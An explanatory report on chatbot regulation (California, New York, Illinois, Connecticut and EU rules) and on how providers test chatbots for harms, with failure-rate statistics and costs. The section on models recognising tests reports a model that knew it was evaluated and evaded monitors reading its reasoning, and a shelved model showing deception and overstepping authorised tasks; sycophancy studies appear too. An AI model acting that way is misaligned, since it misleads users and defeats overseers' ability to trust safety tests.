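# How chatbot providers comply with AI safety and consumer protection laws in practice

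## Which laws apply to a chatbot and whom they bind

A chatbot is a program that holds a conversation with a person by text or voice. Current chatbots run on large language models, which learn from very large collections of text how to produce a fitting reply. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic offer general assistants, smaller firms sell chatbots that act as friends or romantic partners, and banks use chatbots to answer their customers. Any company that offers a chatbot to the public is a provider in the everyday sense, but each statute has its own term for the companies it binds, and these terms do not all cover the same companies.

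According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, 2025 was the first year in which several states introduced or enacted bills specifically on chatbots. The group's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* lists nearly 126 such bills across 37 states. Congress has done little, so the US rules specific to chatbots are state laws, which a federal act could still override.

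Four groups of laws now apply to chatbots. Frontier-model laws bind the companies that train the most capable models, and deal with catastrophic risks. Companion-chatbot laws bind whoever offers users a human-like chatbot, and deal mostly with deception, suicide and child safety. General consumer protection law binds every business. The EU AI Act covers both models and finished products.

### Laws for the most capable models

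California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, was the first American law of this kind. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. According to Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?*, a frontier model is a foundation model (a large general-purpose model that developers reuse across many applications) trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A frontier developer with yearly revenue above $500 million is a large frontier developer and has heavier duties, chiefly publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Brookings estimates that the law covers five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The exact number is uncertain because outsiders mostly don't know how much computing each company uses for training.

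New York followed with the RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education Act). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, complaining in a memorandum that the bill lacked "adequate specificity", and signed the agreed amendments on 27 March 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The original bill's test for covered models also considered whether the computing for a model cost more than $100 million, but the final version uses California's test instead (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). The act's duties begin on 1 January 2027, with separate tiers for ordinary and large frontier developers, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will write the detailed rules (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier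 AI Models*, 2026).

Illinois became the third state with a frontier AI safety law, through an act that the legislature sent to the governor on 26 June 2026. The act's disclosure filing requirement and whistleblower protections apply from 1 January 2027, and its requirements for a safety framework and a yearly audit apply from 1 January 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states together have created "a de facto national compliance standard", because developers will not run separate models for separate states.

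The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* counts operations from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning (further training on narrower data), reinforcement learning or other material modification. A model just under the threshold can therefore cross it through an update.

These laws have little to do with an ordinary conversation that goes wrong. The definition of catastrophic risk in the same text does not cover a chatbot that drives one teenager to suicide. The risk must be of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading the control of its developer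 or user.

### Laws for companion chatbots and children

New York also had the first AI companion law in force. Article 47 of its General Business Law has applied since 5 November 2025, according to the governor's announcement, *Governor Hochul Announces Safeguards for AI Companions Operating in New York State*, carried by Flack Broadcasting. The law requires operators to detect and respond to signs of self-harm and to tell users at intervals that they are talking to a machine.

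The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires an operator to issue a notice if a reasonable person would mistake the chatbot for a human. The operator may not let the chatbot engage with anyone unless the operator maintains a protocol for suicide and self-harm and must publish details of that protocol. The law also had three rules for users whom the operator knows to be minors, but California has since repealed them. From 1 July 2027, operators must also send the state's Office of Suicide Prevention a yearly count of their referrals to crisis services.

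By September 2026, twelve states had companion bot laws. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) lists the laws in New York, California and Hawaii as already in force, with those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington to follow in 2027. All twelve require disclosure that the user is talking to an AI system and a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. All but New York's and Rhode Island's add duties toward minors.

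Two stricter laws came after that count. On 10 September 2026 Newsom signed SB 1119, named Adam's Law in its text. An operator must either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. If it admits children, it must assess the risks to them before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, publish a child safety policy, maintain a crisis response protocol and set restrictive defaults that only a parent can change. It must later undergo independent audits, by 1 January 2029 for existing products. An operator that keeps children out has far fewer duties. It must check users' ages and publish a description of how it does so (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*).

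Hochul signed New York's S9051B on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, which gives providers 65 days to prepare. Its design differs from that of California's law. *S. 9051--B* (New York State Senate, 2026) lists twelve "unsafe AI companion features", including claims to have human emotions, flattery, and the use of personal matters the user disclosed more than twelve hours earlier. An operator may offer these features only to users it has determined, by a permitted method, are not minors. In *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026), Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum says the law raises questions about "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

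### Consumer protection law

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices, and states have equivalent laws. These laws long predate chatbots and contain no computing threshold or definition of a chatbot. State attorneys general already use them against chatbot companies. Levy reports that eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that its chatbot hurt children and deceived adults in breach of state consumer protection law. Kentucky's attorney general had already brought what was reportedly the first state lawsuit against a companion chatbot company, according to JD Supra's *New York Laws “RAISE” the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*.

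A provider that is exempt from a chatbot statute is still subject to other laws. SB 243 and Adam's Law each contain a clause making their duties cumulative, so a provider that complies with either must still meet its obligations under other laws.

### The EU AI Act after the Digital Omnibus

The EU AI Act applies to companies that place AI systems or general-purpose AI models on the European market "irrespective of whether those providers are established or located within the Union" (Article 2, as given in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). It therefore covers an American company with European users.

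The Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, moved some of the EU AI Act's dates. The largest change concerns high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The rules for uses listed in Annex III of the Act now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for AI in products already subject to EU safety law start on 2 August 2028, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) sets out. A chatbot for general conversation is not normally high-risk, so its provider gains little from this postponement.

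Nearly all of the EU AI Act's most important dates for chatbots have passed. The rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. *Article 113, EU AI Act*, in its original form, delayed only the article on fines for model providers, which took effect a year later. The duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system began on 2 August 2026. Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, confirms in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* that the Omnibus did not defer this duty. Article 50(2) separately requires providers to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video so that software can recognise them as artificial. Systems on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to comply, while newer ones had no grace period.

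New prohibitions also began on 2 December 2026 for AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual imagery of identifiable people without their consent. A general chatbot with an image generator can fall under them even if nobody designed it for that purpose. Under the text in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the prohibitions apply if such output is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks adequate safeguards.

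### The laws side by side

| Law | Whom it binds | What triggers it | When its duties start | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Frontier developers, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | 1 January 2026 | Attorney general |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Frontier developers, in two tiers | California's test | 1 January 2027 | Department of Financial Services |
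| Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Illinois) | Frontier developers, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | More than 10²⁶ operations, later fine-tuning included | 1 January 2027; framework and audit 1 January 2028 | Attorney general; the state emergency agency for disclosure filings |
| General Business Law Article 47 (New York) | Operators of AI companions | Offering an AI system that simulates a human relationship | 5 November 2025 | Attorney general |
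| SB 243 (California) | Operators of companion chatbot platforms | Making a companion chatbot platform available in the state | 1 January 2026; yearly reports from 1 July 2027 | Injured persons, by civil suit |
| Companion laws of Hawaii, Georgia, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington | Companies offering companion bots | Human-like features and a continuing relationship | Hawaii in force; the rest in 2027 | Differs by state |
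| Companion laws of Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska | Companies offering conversational bots | Simulating human conversation | 2027 | Differs by state |
| Adam's Law (California) | Operators of companion chatbots | Making a companion chatbot available; most duties only if children may use it | Age rule 1 January 2027; most others 1 July 2027; first audits by 1 January 2029 | Public prosecutors; harmed children and their parents |
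| S9051B (New York) | Operators of covered AI companions | Giving unsafe features to anyone not shown to be an adult | 1 January 2027 | Attorney general |
| FTC Act Section 5 and state equivalents | Businesses generally | An unfair or deceptive practice | In force | Federal Trade Commission; state attorneys general |
| EU AI Act, model rules | Providers of general-purpose models | Placing a model on the EU market | 2 August 2025 | AI Office |
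| EU AI Act, chatbot transparency | Providers of AI systems | Offering a system that talks to people or generates content | 2 August 2026; marking by older systems 2 December 2026 | AI Office or national authorities |

### What counts as a companion chatbot

To meet California's definition, a product must be an AI system with a natural language interface, give adaptive, human-like responses, and be "capable of meeting a user's social needs", which includes showing human-like features and being able to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions. SB 243 excludes bots used only for customer service and similar business or technical purposes, video game characters that cannot discuss topics outside the game, and simple voice assistants in stand-alone devices. Adam's Law adopts the same definition.

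A companion app clearly meets every part of the definition if it has a name and a personality, remembers the user's day, and asks about it the next evening.

A general assistant with memory is harder to classify, and far more people use one. The definition depends on what the system can do, and an assistant that recalls earlier conversations can comfort a lonely user every night if the user wants it to, even if its maker meant it for drafting emails and explaining homework. For this reason, Eichen and Leong conclude that the law is likely to cover some general-purpose chatbots. The exclusion for productivity tools probably does not exempt them, since it covers only a bot "used only for" such work.

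Removing the assistant's memory might take it outside the law, depending on what counts as an "interaction", which SB 243 does not define. The term could mean a whole session or a single message. If it means a single message, even an assistant that forgets everything overnight maintains some continuity across several interactions. The Future of Privacy Forum warned that providers of general-purpose products may face continuing uncertainty over such questions. Switching memory off by default is even less likely to take an assistant outside the law. Adam's Law requires that default for children but lets a parent reverse it, which suggests that a companion chatbot with its memory off is still a companion chatbot.

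A bank's customer service bot falls outside the California definition as long as customers use it only for customer service. Modern service bots often run on the same models as general assistants, however, and a customer can ask one for advice on a divorce. In California, the bank can at least argue from how customers actually use the bot. New York's S9051B exempts a bot only if it "is unable to respond on topics outside of the specified purpose", so a bank that wants this exemption must restrict the bot technically and check that the restriction holds. Hawaii has no business exception, according to Tobey and colleagues, so the bank would have to argue there that its bot forms no relationship with anyone.

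The laws of Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska apply whether or not a chatbot forms a relationship with its user. Tobey and colleagues quote them as covering any bot that "simulates human conversation and interaction" by text, audio or video. That includes companion apps and general assistants, with or without memory, and it would include a bank's bot if those states did not exempt business uses. New York's new law is about as wide, defining a covered AI companion as any generative AI system with a natural language interface that provides ongoing, adaptive responses. A national provider of a general assistant therefore gains little from showing that its product falls outside California's definition, since these six states' laws plainly cover it.

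### The company that trains the model and the company that builds the product

Many chatbots involve two companies. One trains the model and sells access to it. The other writes the model's instructions, designs the app, signs up users and often adds some training of its own. Most of the laws apply mainly to one company or the other.

Frontier-model duties fall on whoever trains the model. The Illinois text defines a frontier developer as a person who trains a frontier model or initiates its training. Frontier developers must publish a transparency report when they deploy a new frontier model, report critical safety incidents and protect employees who raise concerns. Large frontier developers must also meet the safety framework and audit requirements. A company that builds an app on someone else's model has none of these duties.

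Companion-chatbot laws place duties on the company that provides the chatbot to users. California defines an operator as whoever makes the chatbot available to a user in the state, so the app company is responsible for the AI disclosures, crisis protocol, age check and protections for children. A supplier that provides the model only to the app company is not an operator under the law's plain wording. New York's definition is wider in one respect, because it includes affiliates, subsidiaries and beneficial owners that provide the companion to a user. S9051B also directs courts to hold affiliated companies jointly liable if they structured themselves to escape liability. A company such as OpenAI, which trains its own models and runs its own chatbot, has the duties of both a model developer and a chatbot operator.

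The Illinois definition leaves unclear whether an app company trains a frontier model when it fine-tunes one whose weights are public. The definition adds the computing used in the original training run to that of any fine-tuning "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". Read literally, this might mean that an app company has trained a frontier model after a few days of fine-tuning, because another company's 10²⁶ operations count toward its total. A narrower reading counts the original run only for the company that performed it. For an app company with more than $500 million in revenue, the reading determines whether it must have a safety framework and an audit.

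The Illinois act and the EU AI Act use "deploy" differently. In the Illinois act, a developer *deploys* a model by making it available to third parties, while in the EU AI Act a *deployer* is an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, such as a bank that buys a chatbot and puts it on its website. Under the EU act, the company that built the chatbot is a *provider* of an AI system, even if it rents the underlying model, and must meet the transparency duties that apply to the chatbot's design. The company that developed the model is also a provider, but of a general-purpose model, and its duties include giving documentation to those who build on it.

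Which European authority supervises a chatbot also depends on who makes the underlying model. The amended Article 75 on EUR-Lex gives the AI Office in Brussels exclusive competence, with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement, when the same company or corporate group makes both the model and the chatbot. The AI Office has the same competence over systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine. National authorities supervise independent companies that build apps on another company's model.

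### The gap in California's rules for minors

When operators knew a user was a minor, SB 243 required them to disclose that the user was interacting with AI, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and against the chatbot urging sexual conduct. Adam's Law deletes all three duties. The chaptered text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) restates the old section without them and sets no later date for the deletion, so the deletion takes effect with the rest of the act on 1 January 2027. The sections that contain the new protections for children do not become operative until 1 July 2027.

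This leaves a gap from 1 January to 30 June 2027, though some duties still apply. Operators must provide every user with the crisis protocol and the notice against mistaking the chatbot for a human, and must warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors. The duty to determine users' ages is not delayed either. An operator may skip the age check if it applies the children's protections to everyone, but the sections containing those protections do not operate until July. An operator that chooses this option in January therefore arguably has nothing to apply under it for half a year. If it checks ages instead, it must sort its users before California requires it to treat children any differently.

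This interpretation is based on SB 1119 alone and could change if another bill from the same session amended the same section. Children still have some legal protection during the gap, because consumer protection law continues to apply and S9051B takes effect in New York on the same 1 January. A provider has little to gain by removing its break reminders in January and building stricter ones for July. If a child came to harm in between, the removal would be awkward to explain in court.

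### An invented provider and the problem of false positives

Costs and error rates depend on scale, so the calculations use one set of figures for an invented provider. It runs a general assistant with memory and has 10 million weekly users in the United States, 1 million of them in California. Five per cent of users are under 18, which makes 500,000 minors nationally and, at the same rate, 50,000 in California. Users hold 100 million conversations a week, and yearly revenue is $600 million. With that revenue, the provider is a large frontier developer if it trains a frontier model. It also cannot use the exemption from child safety audits that Adam's Law gives, until 2032, to operators with less than $500 million in revenue.

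A company of this size cannot have people read 100 million conversations, so it relies on classifiers, which are models that sort users, messages or conversations into categories such as "likely under 18" or "at risk of self-harm". A classifier usually produces a score, and the provider sets the threshold above which the system acts. The classifier can flag a case wrongly, such as by taking an adult for a child (a false positive), or miss a case it should have flagged, such as a child it takes for an adult (a false negative).

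Suppose the example provider's age classifier flags 90% of minors and 5% of adults (these rates are invented). It would flag 450,000 of the 500,000 minors and 475,000 of the 9.5 million adults, so slightly more than half of the people it treats as minors would be adults. This can happen without any fault in the classifier, because adults outnumber minors nineteen to one and even a 5% error rate among them produces more flags than a 90% detection rate among minors.

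Raising the threshold reduces the number of adults wrongly flagged but lets more minors pass as adults. If the classifier flags only 1% of adults but 70% of minors, wrongly flagged adults fall to 95,000, while minors who pass as adults triple from 50,000 to 150,000. False alarms are a bigger problem when the event is rarer. A classifier that looks for suicidal intent and wrongly flags one in a thousand harmless conversations would produce about 100,000 false alarms a week.

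## Safety testing before release

When a chatbot has 100 million conversations a week, even a rare kind of bad reply happens often. California therefore requires providers to check for dangerous behaviour before release and document what they find. Its laws don't specify how to check or how much bad behaviour is too much.

### What a provider must assess and publish

From 1 July 2027, Adam's Law requires an operator that admits children to complete a risk assessment before it releases a new or substantially modified companion chatbot. The assessment concerns four "covered harms" to a child from using the chatbot: foreseeable physical or financial harm, severe psychological or emotional harm, highly offensive intrusions on privacy, and unlawful discrimination. Under the chaptered text on GovBuddy, the operator must summarise the results of "any evaluation of each covered harm" and outline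 the methods used. It must also cite the public benchmarks and research it consulted, and describe any tests of its own and any child safety experts who helped it develop new tests.

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a scoring method. An operator that relies only on public benchmarks must justify not running other tests. A model can become tuned to a public benchmark, either because developers do it on purpose or because the questions end up in the training data. A good score is then weak evidence of how the model will behave in new conversations. Public benchmarks also can't cover the memory, personality and instructions of a particular product.

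The word "any" may weaken the duty, since an operator that never tested for discrimination has no results to summarise. But the assessment must also be "comprehensive", which a court might read as requiring such tests. According to the Assembly privacy committee's analysis, the June 2026 draft required operators to assess the likelihood of each harm, differences in risk between age groups, children's known vulnerabilities, and data from actual use. Industry groups objected to "overly prescriptive" obligations, and the enacted text contains none of these four requirements.

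After the assessment, the operator must take and document measures that "reasonably mitigate" the risks it found. A separate provision requires "reasonable measures" to prevent fourteen behaviours toward children, including encouraging self-harm or disordered eating, simulating romantic interest, claiming to be conscious and flattering a child excessively. This list is the closest thing in the act to a test specification. The public will see only a high-level child safety policy, and the operator keeps the assessment until an outside auditor asks for it.

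SB 53 deals with larger dangers and makes more of the results public. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and comply with a frontier AI framework. In it, the company explains which capabilities it treats as potentially catastrophic, how it tests for them, which safeguards it then applies and how it uses outside assessors. The company chooses its own thresholds, but it breaks the law if it departs from the framework after publishing it. It must publish and justify any material change to the framework within 30 days.

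Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report by the day it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. A smaller developer's report needs only basic product details such as the release date, languages, intended uses, restrictions and a way to contact the company. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. It can include all this in the system card, which developers already publish with a new model to report tests and known risks. SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

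If the example provider trains a frontier model, its report could satisfy SB 53 without mentioning teenagers, because the assessments in it cover only catastrophic risks. If the provider uses a supplier's model instead, it must still do the child safety assessment. The supplier's system card will only partly help with that assessment, because the provider's own instructions and memory feature change how the model behaves.

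### Why "capable of" is stricter than "reasonable measures"

In 2025 California's legislature passed a much stricter bill, *AB 1064*, which would have prohibited offering children a companion chatbot that was "foreseeably capable" of harmful behaviour such as encouraging self-harm. Governor Newsom vetoed it, objecting to "such broad restrictions" (Tech Policy Press, *Newsom Sides With Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff*).

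A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word and usually picks among the likely ones with some randomness, so the same question can produce different replies. Training and filters make a harmful reply less likely, but nobody can show that they make it impossible. A single transcript in which a chatbot encourages self-harm proves that it is capable of doing so, even if a million other transcripts are harmless. If the example provider, with about 100 million conversations a week, reduced such replies to one in 10 million conversations, it would still have about ten a week, and each would be evidence that its chatbot can encourage self-harm.

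A duty to take reasonable measures concerns the provider's effort, so the same ten replies would not settle whether the provider complied. It could still show what it tested, what it fixed and why it judged the remaining risk acceptable.

Connecticut came close to adopting the stricter rule. DLA Piper's *Unpacking SB5* (2026) quotes a version of the state's bill that barred companion chatbots for minors if it was "reasonably foreseeable" that the companion "is capable of" any of a list of harms. The firm warned that such a law might effectively ban chatbots for under-18s. The General Assembly's bill analysis summarises the rule the same way, and Tobey and colleagues repeated it in September.

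The law Connecticut enacted is different. Section 6 of the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) lets an operator serve users it knows or has reason to believe are minors if it has measures in place that "meet or exceed industry standards" to prevent the listed behaviours. Ropes & Gray's *Connecticut Enacts Sweeping AI Law Covering Employment, Healthcare and Online Safety* (2026) also describes the duty as requiring industry-standard safeguards. The enacted definition of a companion is also narrower than the one Tobey and colleagues quote, covering only systems able to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions. On this point, Connecticut's law resembles California's rather than those of Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska.

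From 1 January 2027, a provider in Connecticut has to keep up with its industry, which is achievable but vague because the act doesn't identify a standard. If the industry's standard means common practice, weak testing across the industry would lower the requirement for everyone, and one large company's improvement might raise it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* points out that the list contains undefined terms, such as "inappropriate emotional dependence", which a tester must interpret before counting failures.

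### How a test programme works

Neither state prescribes a method. A provider that wanted to test whether its chatbot encourages disordered eating might proceed as follows.

Testers first turn the legal phrase into behaviour that a grader can recognise. For example, a chatbot fails if it gives a 14-year-old a 600-calorie diet or praises a skipped meal. Testers also need to write down that explaining what anorexia is should count as a pass, because otherwise a chatbot that refuses to discuss food at all would get a perfect score. Clinicians who treat eating disorders should help write these rules.

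Providers then need test conversations, which can be scripted, simulated or real. A scripted conversation uses the same user messages every time, which makes two versions of a chatbot easy to compare, but the script can't react to the replies. In a simulated conversation, a second language model plays the child. The simulated child might ask for help with a school project on nutrition, mention a swimming competition twenty messages later, and only then ask how to hide from their mother that they aren't eating. Simulations cost little to run and are varied, but the simulated child may not resemble any real 14-year-old. Real conversations are better test material, but Adam's Law restricts what operators may do with children's data. It allows uses necessary to protect users' safety, which probably covers some testing.

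The testers then run each conversation many times against the complete product, with its memory, instructions and filters switched on. Many of the runs should be long, because a test that stops after two messages would miss a case like the swimmer's.

People can't read tens of thousands of long transcripts, so another model grades them all and clinicians grade a sample. The sample must include transcripts that the model passed, so that testers can estimate how many failures it misses. Two clinicians should grade each sampled transcript separately to check whether the grading rules are clear enough for experts to reach the same result.

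The provider should set its release threshold before it sees the test results, because afterwards it can easily find reasons to discount the failures. The threshold can vary with severity, so that a release is allowed some cases of clumsy praise but no instructions on self-harm.

If the chatbot misses the threshold, engineers can rewrite its instructions, train it further or add a filter that blocks certain replies. They then retest it on new conversations, because the fix may work only on the old ones. They must also rerun harmless conversations to check that the chatbot hasn't begun refusing ordinary requests, such as help with a recipe. They need to retest after later updates too.

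### What tests of real chatbots have found

Stanford computer scientists led by Myra Cheng tested 11 models for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. According to the committee analysis, the models validated users' deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49% more often on average than people recruited online did. Human answers are a sensible baseline for a behaviour with no obviously correct level, but a different group of people would have produced a different figure. In experiments, a single conversation with a sycophantic model made participants more convinced that they were right and less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict. Participants also trusted such models more and wanted to use them again. A provider that tunes its chatbot on user ratings may therefore be training it toward the flattery that Adam's Law requires it to prevent.

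McBain and colleagues, in *Evaluation of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Expert Clinicians in Suicide Risk Assessment* (2025), tested ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini with 30 questions about suicide. Thirteen clinicians first sorted the questions into five levels of risk. The researchers then put each question to each chatbot 100 times, for 9,000 replies in all. None of the chatbots directly answered a question of very high risk, and ChatGPT and Claude always answered those of very low risk. The chatbots didn't meaningfully distinguish between the three levels in between. All three would have had a perfect score on a test containing only the questions of very high risk. The study used single questions, so it can't show how the chatbots respond in a long conversation.

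OpenAI acknowledged in an August 2025 post, *Helping people when they need it most*, that ChatGPT's safeguards were less reliable in long conversations, where parts of the model's safety training may degrade. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when a user first mentioned suicide, but many messages later give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented.

Two months later, OpenAI published figures for an updated GPT-5 in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*. In more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, an automated grader found that the model behaved as OpenAI wanted 91% of the time, up from 77% for the previous version. In separate long, difficult conversations, OpenAI estimated reliability above 95%. These are OpenAI's results on its own tests, for a model it has since replaced, and failures would be much rarer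 in ordinary use. The more important figure for testing in general is how often the clinicians who graded replies for OpenAI agreed with one another, which was only 71% to 77% of the time. If experts disagree about one reply in four, a claimed failure rate of one in 10,000 depends heavily on whose judgement the grader copies.

### How many clean conversations are enough

If a chatbot fails in a fraction *p* of conversations, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when *p* is approximately 3/*n*, a result called the rule of three. After *n* tests with no failures, 3/*n* is the upper 95% confidence bound on the failure rate, because a chatbot with a higher rate would pass all *n* tests less than 5% of the time.

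To show a failure rate below one in 10,000, the provider needs about 30,000 test conversations without a failure. A chatbot at exactly that rate would still fail 10,000 times a week across the example provider's 100 million weekly conversations.

| Clean test conversations | Upper 95% bound on the failure rate | Failures a week at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 1,000,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 |
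| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 100 |

A single failure in 30,000 conversations raises the bound from one in 10,000 to about one in 6,300, and the provider would need about 47,000 conversations to bring it back down. If the grader catches only 80% of failures, the provider needs 37,500 conversations that the grader passes, instead of 30,000, to reach one in 10,000.

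The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent. Running 300 scripts 100 times each gives 30,000 transcripts but only 300 situations, and a chatbot that handles a script well once will probably do so again. If the correlation between runs of the same script is even 0.05, the 30,000 transcripts contain about as much information as 5,000 independent ones, so the bound is about one in 1,700.

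Repeated testing can also mislead. A chatbot that fails once in 10,000 conversations has a 5% chance of passing the 30,000-conversation test by luck. If engineers keep retesting it after fixes that don't work, it has a more than 50% chance of passing at least once within 14 attempts. The provider should therefore keep the results of every attempt, including the failures.

Testing is more manageable when it concentrates on dangerous situations. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 involves a user at risk of self-harm (an invented rate). The example provider would have 100,000 such conversations a week, and a failure rate of one in 10,000 among them would mean ten failures a week. The same 30,000 tests protect users far more if they all resemble those conversations than if they resemble ordinary traffic. A published failure rate is of little use unless the provider also states which conversations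 it counted.

### When a model recognises the test

These statistics are useful only if a model behaves the same way in tests as with the public. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026), reports more signs than before that the model knew it was being evaluated. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. If a model is more careful when it recognises a test, 30,000 clean conversations may show only how it behaves when it knows it is being tested.

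More realistic tests might solve this problem, and comparing test results with a sample of real conversations after release can too, but larger samples don't. A crude prompt in which a supposed child asks for something terrible in the first message is probably easier to recognise as a test than a rambling conversation about homework and a friend who has stopped calling.

Poor safety test results can stop a release. Reuters reported on 28 September 2026, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that OpenAI had dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and difficulty staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2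 Astra in November instead. SB 53 sets no minimum test score for release, so the decision depended on OpenAI's own standard.

### The dispute over OpenAI's framework

In September 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 at least three times that year (Forlini and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May, sets out four categories of risk: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. According to the Midas Project, OpenAI promised to place each new model in one of three risk tiers in each category. The system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September contained no such tiers.

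OpenAI said it was "confident" in its compliance. It had assessed the models under an older document, the Preparedness Framework, which it calls the foundation of its approach. It had given GPT-6 Astra that framework's highest rating for cyber risk. The Midas Project replied that the framework includes no assessment for loss of control.

It is unclear whether OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* commits the company to publishing a risk tier for every model in every category. OpenAI says that it estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and that most of the loss-of-control tiers "remain exploratory", and it defines no tiers for harmful manipulation. But it also says that it currently estimates the severity and probability of loss-of-control risks, and that it reviews the tiers in each category before accepting the remaining risk.

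Those statements matter because SB 53 requires a large developer to publish summaries of the assessments it carries out under its framework. If OpenAI assessed loss of control for GPT-6 Astra, it had to publish a summary. If it made no assessment, it seems to have departed from its framework. OpenAI could best answer that other tests in its system cards, such as those for deception, served as the assessment under a different name. The missing tiers alone don't prove a violation, but it is harder to explain why OpenAI gave no account of loss of control.

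An earlier dispute was also about wording. In February 2026, the Midas Project made a similar accusation about GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI replied that its Preparedness Framework required extra safeguards only when high cyber risk occurred together with long-range autonomy, which it said the model lacked. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" (Fortune, 2026). A law that makes companies follow their own safety frameworks gives them a reason to write vague ones. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) lists how detailed these frameworks should be among the choices California still has to make.

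### What testing costs

The example provider's costs depend mostly on the length of the test conversations. A full run of 30,000 conversations, each with 100 messages of 150 tokens (short pieces of text), would cost about $50,000, or $1.70 per conversation. This assumes prices of $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written. The chatbot and the model playing the user both reread the conversation before each reply, so together with the grader they read about 765,000 tokens per conversation.

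Clinicians cost more than computing. If two clinicians each review 2,000 transcripts at 15 minutes per transcript, they work 1,000 hours, which costs $150,000 at $150 an hour. Three rounds of testing and fixing would cost about $600,000 for computing and clinicians together. That assumes a single set of conversations can test all fourteen behaviours in Adam's Law. If each behaviour needed its own set of 30,000 conversations, computing alone would cost about $2.1 million over three rounds, and clinicians would probably cost more too.

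Delaying a release may cost as much as testing it. If three rounds of testing take six weeks and the new version would have raised revenue by 2%, the provider loses about $1.4 million in revenue. Testing and delay together then cost between $2 million and $4 million per release, well under 1% of yearly revenue. Most of these inputs are guesses, but a company of this size could still afford testing if all of them were doubled.

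Even the $600,000 version would cost a startup with $3 million in revenue a fifth of that revenue. The American Innovators Network, a trade group, argued against SB 1119, saying it burdens startups disproportionately. Adam's Law offers some relief by letting an operator cover comparable chatbots with one assessment and reuse an assessment made under another law. A small operator could also run fewer tests and accept a weaker bound, if a court would consider that reasonable.

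### What "reasonable" leaves undefined

Adam's Law sets no maximum failure rate, minimum number of tests or required conversation length. An operator could run 300 short conversations or 30,000 long ones and describe either as an evaluation. The act also doesn't settle whether reasonableness depends on the operator's size or on the number of children who would be harmed at the measured failure rate. A startup can do less under the first approach, while the second requires the example provider to do far more than a small competitor whose chatbot fails equally often.

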